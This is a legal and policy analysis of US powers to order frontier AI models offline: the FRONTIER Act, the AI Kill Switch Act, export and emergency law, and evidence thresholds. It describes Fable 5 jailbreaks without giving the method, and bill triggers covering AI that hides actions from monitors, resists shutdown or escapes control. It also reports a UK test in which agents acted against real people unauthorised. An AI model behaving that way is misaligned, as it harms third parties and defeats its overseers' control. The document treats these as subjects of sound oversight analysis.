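A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. He would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within the first 60 days, without asking for reconsideration first. If the bill had applied in June, the Secretary's answer would have been due by 19 June, and Anthropic could have filed in court the morning after the order. But the court would have had no duty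 to act quickly, and the bill gives it no standard for judging the order.

The text as introduced sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the Secretary to lift one when the danger has passed. The company's chance to ask for reconsideration ends on day two, so if it finds and removes the fault on day ten, it must persuade the Secretary informally or convince a court that the shutdown is no longer proportionate. After day 60, the bill offers no route to court. The penalty for breaching an order is up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, but the department must hold a hearing before imposing it. The bill has no criminal penalties.

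The FRONTIER Act limits how long an order can last but keeps most challenges out of court for the first weeks. The AI Kill Switch Act allows court challenges immediately but lets an order run indefinitely. A legislature could combine the first bill's time limit with the second's immediate access to the courts. Anthropic's framework comes close to this, because an emergency restriction would end unless a court upheld it within a set period. The framework would also make the government go to court to keep a restriction, whereas both bills leave it to the developer to go to court to remove one.

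### Prospects in Congress

Neither bill moved quickly. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into eleven bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Those assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was then with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be combined into a single bill for a floor vote in December.

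The main dispute over the package has been about state law rather than emergency orders. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalised. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless Congress passes something at least as strong as its own framework, and it is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would qualify. The bill includes a power to block models, but it leaves more to one official's judgment than the strictest version of Anthropic's plan does.

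Bills that have not become law lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Trahan and Lieu will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Democratic leaders have not agreed on how to handle AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special panel that would take the subject away from them.

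The president, who has rejected calls for AI safety rules, could also veto a law that limits his own powers. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An override is possible because both bills have Republican sponsors, but it would probably take either another shutdown that angered Republicans or a disaster that made them want a stronger power.

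## Whether existing US law allows such orders

Until Congress passes a bill like these, an official who wants to take a model offline has to rely on a statute written for another purpose. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law. He told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any foreign person. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic was the company best placed to test whether the order was lawful, but it negotiated instead of going to court, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out.

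### The two authorities in the June letter

Lutnick's first authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 export law. The section, published by GovInfo, requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging technology and lets him use "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export needs a licence. This wording supports the form of the June order well, because Congress evidently expected letters to single companies. Just Security reports that the department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers.

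The statute's wording supports the substance of the order less well, because interim controls may cover only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President runs an interagency process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to identify technologies essential to national security. The process must include a period for public comment. S&P Global reported that the June letter had no interagency review. Unless officials had already identified frontier models through the statutory process, Lutnick had no identified technology to control. The statute lets officials act before they write a regulation but not before they identify the technology, even though the government could argue that an interim control is useless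 if it has to wait for public comments.

Four House members raised this with Lutnick on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July.

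The second authority, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. It lets the department require a licence when there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a military-intelligence purpose or user (Lutnick's letter, quoted by Gizmodo). Lutnick used it to bar every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons.

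The best defence of that breadth is the risk of "diversion". A Chinese intelligence service might use a front company in Singapore or a stolen log-in in Toronto, so a rule that covered only customers in China would miss it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but says that a worldwide requirement on these grounds has no precedent. The diversion argument would also justify requiring licences for American customers, since a front company in Delaware could hide the same users, but the order required none. The argument is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company knows by name. Lutnick exempted them from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

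The same regulations gave the government a stronger legal basis for a narrower order. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes section 744.6, which requires Americans and American companies to get a licence before "supporting" the military intelligence of certain countries. Support includes any service the provider knows may assist that military intelligence, so the government would not have to prove that anything had been exported. The department can also apply this rule through an "is informed" letter. An order to close accounts linked to Chinese military intelligence would therefore have been much easier to defend, although it would not have stopped other customers from using a jailbreak.

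### Whether a reply from a hosted model is an export

The June order also depends on the claim that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A provider can share a model's weights, its outputs, or access to it while it runs on the provider's servers.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because they are a file containing the working model, and sending it abroad resembles sending any other sensitive file. But ordinary customers of a hosted model never receive that file. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would mainly affect the AI company's staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

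Even for weights, the government must show that they meet the 2018 law's definition of "technology", which is information necessary for the development, production or use of some other product, software or technology. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not identify the items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary. The firm also notes that the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule covered weights but not models as such, so treating the model itself as controlled technology would be unprecedented.

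The argument about outputs starts from the same definition. If Mythos 5 writes a working exploit for a customer in Berlin, the exploit has left the country. It might also be information necessary to develop or use cyberattack software that the regulations already control. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such outputs. This is probably the government's best theory, because it concerns the dangerous part of the model's work.

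The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention any category of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help to build. A control on exploits would also leave a provider free to answer foreigners' questions on unrelated subjects, such as French grammar. To justify a total ban on this basis, the government has to argue that the filters cannot reliably separate exploits from harmless answers, a factual question that it and Anthropic disputed.

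The remaining question is whether the regulations cover access, which the order had to restrict to reach ordinary foreign customers. For people abroad, the regulations require that somebody send or take the item out of the country. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. An Indian engineer in Texas who asks Fable 5 to fix a program gets a corrected program but learns nothing about the model's weights or design.

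The bureau's treatment of cloud services supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on the bureau's website after the June order. An agency can change its position, but it would normally have to explain why, and Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for treating hosted models differently from other cloud software.

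A change would also affect many people besides AI developers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Bombach, 2026) warns companies that their own tools may send requests to a restricted model automatically. If access is an export, an American bank could break the law when a foreign employee in New York uses an internal program that sends requests to Fable 5, even if the employee does not know it does.

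The government's main reply is that selling enough access gradually transfers the technology through distillation. A rival laboratory can train its own model on a model's answers and gain some of its abilities without ever seeing the weights. Anthropic could hardly dismiss this danger, since it has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of distillation.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can barely read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation. The analogy is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion is part of the deemed-export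 rule. The cloud opinions matter more for customers abroad.

A laboratory copying a model through distillation needs answers in bulk, while a translator in Lisbon sends a few dozen questions a day. This difference also weakens the government's case, because the risk of copying might justify limits on bulk querying, or on customers who hide who they are, but it does not explain why the translator needs a licence.

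Anthropic might have had another defence in section 734.7, which exempts published software. This defence seems weak for a hosted model, though the essay calls it "a plausible out". The exemption covers software that the public can get and pass on freely, and Anthropic never gave its customers the software. The exemption fits open models much better, because export law generally does not apply to weights once a developer publishes them without restrictions, even though open models are the hardest for a government to recall.

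Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay often agree more than their headline conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he already thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. The Harvard essay, written with access to the text, found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay is more convincing about the order Lutnick actually sent, because he did not limit it to weights, which Rozenshtein thought fit export law best, or use the theory about outputs. The export rules probably allow a control on weights and might allow one on dangerous outputs, but it is hard to find authority in them for a ban on all foreign use. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, think the whole framework unsuitable because Congress and the bureau built it for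 "discrete transfers of static information between known parties".

### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress has considered closing this gap with the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, which would add "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can control, alongside exports and transfers. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. This would include a customer in Paris or a foreign engineer in Texas using a server in Oregon. The department could require providers of such access to get a licence, and punish those who provide it without one.

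The Secretary would first have to determine that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. That threshold is low, since almost any frontier model could pose such a risk. He would have to keep one House and one Senate committee informed about planned regulations, including the danger they address and their effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval. Because this duty mentions only regulations, a Secretary who sent another letter to one company could argue that he had nothing to report.

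The bill would fix the government's biggest legal problem, because remote access would no longer have to count as a release. Two other problems would remain. The model would still have to be an item that the 2018 law covers, and if the Secretary relied on section 4817 again, he would still need an identified technology.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, according to WTFVote. PolicySoup still listed the House bill as in committee in August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

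Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. The bill is modest evidence, because a vote by one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bureau's cloud opinions are better evidence, because they show how it read the law for years before it wanted a different answer.

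### Emergency powers and defence production

If export law does not authorize such orders, the government might invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, which lets the President control transactions involving foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Massey (2025) describes the President's powers over foreign access to AI models, under this and other laws, as "sweeping". The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the government would not need to argue that a customer had received the underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review essay nevertheless argues that IEEPA is an even weaker legal basis than the export rules.

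The main legal objection to issuing such orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using the Act to control "informational materials". Congress wanted to keep sanctions from blocking the exchange of books, films and news, and a model's written answers closely resemble such materials. The government could reply that the Treasury's exemption covers only materials that already exist, whereas a model generates its answer after the customer asks. It could also argue that a working exploit is a tool. Neither argument does much to justify a ban that also covers essays and recipes. The Treasury also faces a practical problem because it has no direct equivalent of the Commerce Department's "is informed" letter.

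The Supreme Court has since made broad readings of IEEPA riskier. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, it held six to three that the President's power under the Act to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case.

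The ruling does not decide the question for AI. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution gives to Congress, whereas IEEPA is meant for blocking dealings with foreigners. A nineteen-day order against one company is also a smaller matter than tariffs on most of the world's trade. But the case shows that a majority will not read a general word in an emergency law as granting a large new power, and a lawyer could use the same reasoning against a broad reading of "release" in an export law. A general licensing system built from such letters would be most vulnerable to the doctrine. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025, before the ruling, that a scheme of model approvals would need new legislation because of this doctrine.

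The rules on information and communications technology supply chains are a worse fit for such orders. They rest on Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American technology and services. The President designed them to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States, and under them, agencies decide which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. Using them to stop an American company from serving a Canadian customer would reverse their purpose.

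The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, applies to domestic business. Title I lets the President give government contracts priority and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. In theory, he could direct scarce chips to developers who accept safety conditions, or make a developer work on something other than a dangerous model. The Institute for Law & AI calls such uses unprecedentedly aggressive. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic two administrations used the Act to increase production of masks and vaccines rather than restrict it. When the institute wrote in 2024, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so any later use would depend on Congress renewing it.

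Other parts of the Act are more useful for gathering information than for withdrawing a model. Section 705 lets the President demand data from companies, and the Biden administration used the Act to require reports on large training runs and safety tests. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the President has approved, which could include an agreement to pause. A President could use these powers to learn that a model was dangerous and to help willing companies hold it back, but would need a different law to compel a company that refused.

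### Free speech and prior restraint

Even a clear statute would have to respect the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher think this protection probably covers training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with one another, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They think outputs are probably protected when a person uses the model to express something, as the user's speech, not the model's.

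In their main precedent, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence from the government to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The courts treated his source code as speech, although the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not extend that protection to object code. The decision is not binding. Bernstein also wanted to explain his ideas to other researchers, whereas most of Anthropic's customers wanted to run a program that they would never read.

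Customers might do better by claiming a right to receive information. The Supreme Court has protected Americans who wanted to read foreign propaganda, even though its foreign authors had no such rights. An American cut off from Fable 5 could use that precedent, while a user in Brazil would probably have no constitutional claim. The government would answer that its order barred only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. That answer is less convincing if officials knew that the company could not tell American users from foreign ones.

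A court that accepted one of these claims would ask whether the order was a prior restraint, a ban imposed before anybody speaks. Courts presume that a direct ban on particular speech is unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government can defend one only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Courts are more lenient toward licensing schemes that have procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof, act within a short fixed period and get a prompt decision from a court.

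Mark and Scher count limits on hosted access as part of this second group, and they think a proper approval scheme would survive a court challenge. The June order looks much weaker by the same test. It had no end date, made Anthropic apply for permission, and did not require the government to justify itself to a judge. If a hosted model's answers count as speech, these features might matter more than the government's reasons for acting.

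But a court might never reach that question. Judges have often distinguished between what software expresses and what it does. A working cyberattack easily counts as something software does, but a ban on the whole model is harder to defend on that basis.

### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

A customer has asked a court to decide some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement. Anthropic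 is not a party to the suit.

Legion claims that the order exceeds both the 2018 export law and IEEPA, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It disputes that access to a hosted model is a release of technology. It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which the Berman Amendment exempts from IEEPA. Lutnick had not cited IEEPA, so the IEEPA arguments are mainly a precaution against a defence that the government might raise later.

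Legion's best argument is about the meaning of "export" and "release". Judges are reluctant to second-guess an agency on whether a foreign spy service might misuse a model, but since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 they have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge could therefore accept everything the government says about the jailbreak and still find that the export law does not cover a chatbot's customers. Cremean (2026), however, argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions.

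On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, which would hear any appeal in Legion's case, rejected Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's supply-chain label. The court found that the Defense Secretary had stayed within his authority (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) and rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and a related case continued in the Ninth Circuit. The ruling makes a retaliation claim harder to win in Washington, but it concerned the government's choice of its own suppliers under a procurement law and did not decide whether officials may stop a company from serving the public.

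Legion may not get an answer either. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after the company sued, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December. The government can argue there is nothing left to decide. Legion can point out that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. If the judge accepts the government's argument and dismisses the case, the department could send the same letter to another developer without any court having ruled on whether the first was lawful.

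## How much evidence of danger should be required

Under any statute, an official has to decide whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify an order. The official could mistakenly withdraw a model that would have done no serious harm, or leave a dangerous one in use. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common.

### Weighing one mistake against the other

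One way to choose is to compare the harm an order can be expected to prevent with what the order costs. On this rule, officials should restrict a model if

p × H × e > C

Here p is the probability that the model will contribute to a serious harm if it stays available, H is the size of that harm, and e is the share of the expected harm that the order would prevent. That share is usually less than 1 because some attackers will switch to another model. C is the loss to everyone who can no longer use the model, including people who used it for defence.

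Suppose, as an invented example, that an order costs $70 million and would prevent half of the expected harm. If the harm would be $1 billion, the rule favours an order only when p is above 14%. If the harm would be $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. Two officials can therefore agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still disagree about the order, because one is picturing a large theft of data and the other a blackout across several states.

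### Why most alarms would be false

Dangerous models are probably rare, so even a good test can flag many more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose that 1 model in 200 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Among 20,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous models and 995 of the 19,900 safe ones. About eleven of every twelve orders based on this test would therefore restrict a safe model.

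Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the harm. With the illustrative costs above, 8% is too low to justify an order against a $1 billion harm but far more than enough for a $100 billion one. In the second case, the rule would keep even untested models off the market, because the starting probability of 0.5% is already above the 0.14% threshold. A clean test result would lower the probability to about 0.05%, and the model could go on sale. For the largest harms, then, the rule supports testing before release more than emergency orders afterwards.

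If a flagged model also fails a second test with the same error rates, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 8% to about 62%. This assumes that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, which won't be true if the laboratories running them use the same benchmark or start from the same report.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all losses alike, but some harms are permanent, while officials can lift an order. A short order also gives officials time to learn more. If a one-week order costs a quarter as much as the full one, or $17.5 million, and prevents the same share of a $1 billion harm, it is justified if the probability of that harm is only 3.5%. That is a good argument for requiring less evidence in the first days and more later. The argument is weaker if the order itself does lasting damage, for example by driving customers to a foreign supplier.

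Nobody knows p either, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. For a $10 trillion disaster, the required probability falls to 0.0014%, which no evaluation could distinguish from zero, so an official could justify nearly any order by imagining a worse disaster. But ignoring small probabilities of enormous harm would be reckless, so the law might do better to require a specific account of how the harm would happen: which ability the attackers would use, who they might be, and why the safeguards would not stop them.

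The rule also applies to each order separately, so it leaves out the cumulative effects of frequent orders. If eleven of every twelve orders are mistakes, stopping one dangerous model will cost about $840 million. That is too much to prevent $500 million of harm but well worth it to prevent $50 billion. But frequent orders may also lead developers to delay releases or stop telling officials about weaknesses, and after enough false alarms a company may not believe a correct warning.

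Finally, the people who supply the estimates have reasons to distort them. Officials have reason to overstate the danger, because voters will blame them for an attack they failed to prevent but seldom for research their orders delayed. A developer's rivals also gain from overstating it, while a developer facing an order gains from understating it. Developers can also gain from exaggerating the danger, since this makes their models sound powerful. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony that Anthropic had spent months warning about the cyber abilities of its Mythos-class models, and then had to argue that models already on the market could do similar things.

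### How low existing and proposed triggers are

A trigger sets both how likely the harm must be and how strong the evidence of that likelihood must be, and the two are easy to confuse. A law can sensibly require strong evidence of a small probability, such as solid proof that a model gives attackers a 1% chance of disabling a power grid. Most triggers now in use or under discussion are vague about at least one of these requirements.

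| Rule | What officials must find | How likely the harm must be | Whether the harm must be close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule cited in the June letter | An unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence | Not stated | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | Merely possible | No |
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | "Foreseeable and material" | Probably not |
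| California's proposal | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans lose control | Not stated | Yes, for the first ground |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Some incidents involve no harm | The incident is already past |

All of them are looser than the test for direct bans on speech that Mark and Scher describe.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", a standard that requires much less than a disaster about to happen. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" describes the risk and not the harm. A risk is present as soon as the harm is possible, so a model that might help someone build a biological weapon three years from now poses a present risk today. A judge might be reluctant to read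 such an important word as nearly meaningless, but the definition favours the government.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" does more to limit the Secretary. It requires a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

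- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions are strict about the size and kind of harm. A thousand unconnected ransomware attacks costing $2 million each would not qualify, and neither would a fall in share prices. The conditions are much less strict about probability, because the bill doesn't specify what probability counts as "material". If a court accepted 1%, the Secretary could act at one fourteenth of the probability that the illustrative rule requires for a $1 billion harm. For the first 45 days, he would need only a preliminary determination.

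Another section of the bill does include a balancing test. Licensed outside verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's precautions ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each, which is close to the expected-loss rule. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). But the Secretary can act without a referral, and the emergency section doesn't require him to weigh the benefits of leaving the model in use. Congress could extend the balancing test to emergency orders, or at least to final ones, which the Secretary has weeks to prepare.

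The bill also excludes risks from information that people can find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model, so the term covers Claude, ChatGPT's models and their Chinese competitors. The exclusion applies if the information a model gave an attacker is also in a textbook or a public list of software flaws, but not if it is otherwise available only from rival chatbots. It also covers only information, not attacks that an AI agent might carry out itself.

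A developer accused of helping with weapons would have a second argument. That ground covers only help that is "not publicly available", and the developer would say that help anyone can get from a rival's chatbot is publicly available. The government would answer that the drafters had no reason to rule out other foundation models in the exclusion if those models already counted as public sources. The text leaves the question open, which matters because the developer's argument was Anthropic's main defence in June.

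### When an incident must come first

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can act only if a "covered incident" occurs outside red-teaming or other structured testing. In the U.S. House text, "a credible risk" of an incident appears only in the part about which technical controls companies must maintain.

Yet only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires any damage. In that one, the system does something its developer or operator did not intend and kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The second kind is interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. In the third, the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

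A coding agent that hides a failed step from the software monitoring it might therefore count, even if nobody loses anything. Such behaviour is worth taking seriously because a system that evades monitoring over something trivial may do it again when more is at stake. The bill also requires a proportionate response, which should rule out withdrawing a model over one hidden error, but the company could make that argument only after the order had taken effect.

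It is less clear whether the bill covers a criminal who deliberately uses a model to attack a hospital, since the model is doing what its user wants. The damage ground applies to conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". Elsewhere the bill mentions operators and users separately, so the user's intention probably doesn't matter. On that reading, the Secretary could act if ten patients died, because the developer never intended the attack. The company could reply that the phrase refers to malfunctions, and that a model which follows a user's command has not malfunctioned.

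The loss-of-control ground has the opposite problem. The hacker's goal is also one the developer did not intend, so on a literal reading every successful jailbreak in real use is a loss of control, even if it causes no damage. The bill's examples suggest something narrower, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Congress could avoid both problems by adding a separate ground for misuse, with its own threshold of harm.

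The two bills would give officials very different powers if someone posted a universal jailbreak for hospital attacks online. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model that day if he thought more than 50 people might be hurt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, on its narrower reading, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait until ten people had died or damage had reached $100 million. Amazon's finding in June would probably not have met the AI Kill Switch Act's trigger on either reading, because it came from researchers' tests.

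### What evaluations can show

An official who acts before any incident will usually rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves when left to itself. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, which makes a result that shows no danger harder to trust.

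Tests are better at proving that a model has an ability than at proving that it lacks one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model was more capable than earlier ones and significantly better at simulated cyberattacks that take many steps. A model that completes such an attack in a simulation has some of the skills needed for a real one. Real harm also depends on whether criminals can get past the safeguards, whether they try, and whether the victim's defenders notice.

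Tests of safeguards have a different weakness as grounds for an order. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way to bypass the protections on every system it tested, although those protections varied widely and were improving. If the existence of any bypass were enough to trigger an order, finding one would therefore leave the probability of danger in the earlier example unchanged at 0.5%. Officials learn something useful only when they ask how much the bypass lets a user do and how hard it is to find.

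Tests of behaviour can mislead in both directions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. That is reassuring about those models at those tasks. But in a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to a UK AISI incident report. One agent offered malicious code to a software developer, who refused it. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it then searched about 40,000 records of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

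The institute was measuring the models' maximum abilities when it found a danger it was not looking for. But the incident would be poor evidence for withdrawing a commercial product. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the institute had switched off some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them explicitly what was off limits online. An official who cites a test should have to say which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were running.

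Records of real use can be better evidence than any test. Once officials describe a bypass to a provider, the provider can search its logs to see whether anyone else has used the same method, and on what targets. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customer data for 30 days, so in June it had records going back to the launch. The law could require a provider to run this search within two days of a provisional order and show officials the results. The search would help show whether an attack was under way, though a clean result would not prove that nobody had used a disguised version of the method.

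### What the model adds to existing tools

Officials can probably measure e more easily than the other two quantities that determine an order's expected benefit. They can compare what attackers could do with the model and what they could do with the tools that would remain. If attackers have such good substitutes that the order would prevent only 5% of the harm, the illustrative $70 million order against a $1 billion harm would not be worth its cost even if the harm were certain.

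Anthropic has built this test of added risk into its draft scale for jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores 0, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored as a serious problem, but the same behaviour would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

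One objection is that the baseline keeps rising. If each new model adds only 10% to what attackers can do with the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers can do about 2.6 times as much. Every developer can argue that its own model adds little to what other models already make possible. This may be why the FRONTIER Act's drafters refused to count information from other foundation models as public.

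Both baselines are useful. When officials consider an order against one model, they should compare that model with everything attackers would still have, because the order cannot prevent harm that attackers could do anyway. For industry-wide rules, a comparison with sources other than AI makes more sense, since such rules could restrict all the models together. The first comparison should include a rival's hosted model only while officials leave it on the market, but it should include published weights permanently. Open models are not yet as good as the best closed ones, so withdrawing one of the best closed models can still deny attackers some capability. For example, the UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

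The comparison also has to measure how much time, skill and how many attempts a task takes with each model, not just whether another model can do it. If one model finds a flaw unaided in ten minutes and another needs a skilled user and fifty attempts, a criminal gains a lot from the first, even though both can do the task.

In June, administration officials told Fox Business that six companies, including Amazon, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and reached the whole range of Mythos 5's hacking skills (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that was true, Fable 5 added to the risk, because attackers could gain abilities from it that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had also said at launch that many adversaries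 would value such abilities and try to get around its safeguards.

The evidence reported for the administration's claim is weaker. The NSA told the White House it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). That does not establish that Amazon's method had unlocked everything the guardrails blocked, or what attackers would have gained.

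Anthropic claims that the method reached only abilities that weaker models already had. This does not contradict its warnings about Mythos, because a model can be uniquely dangerous without its safeguards even if a particular jailbreak gives access only to routine abilities. According to CyberScoop, the research behind the order compared how Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus responded to the same requests, and outside experts said the results did not show anyone reaching the dangerous new abilities that worried officials.

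But Anthropic's tests have gaps too. The company did not report how often the other models succeeded or how much help they needed. It also compared the models on the tasks in Amazon's report, which may not be the hardest tasks the method could unlock.

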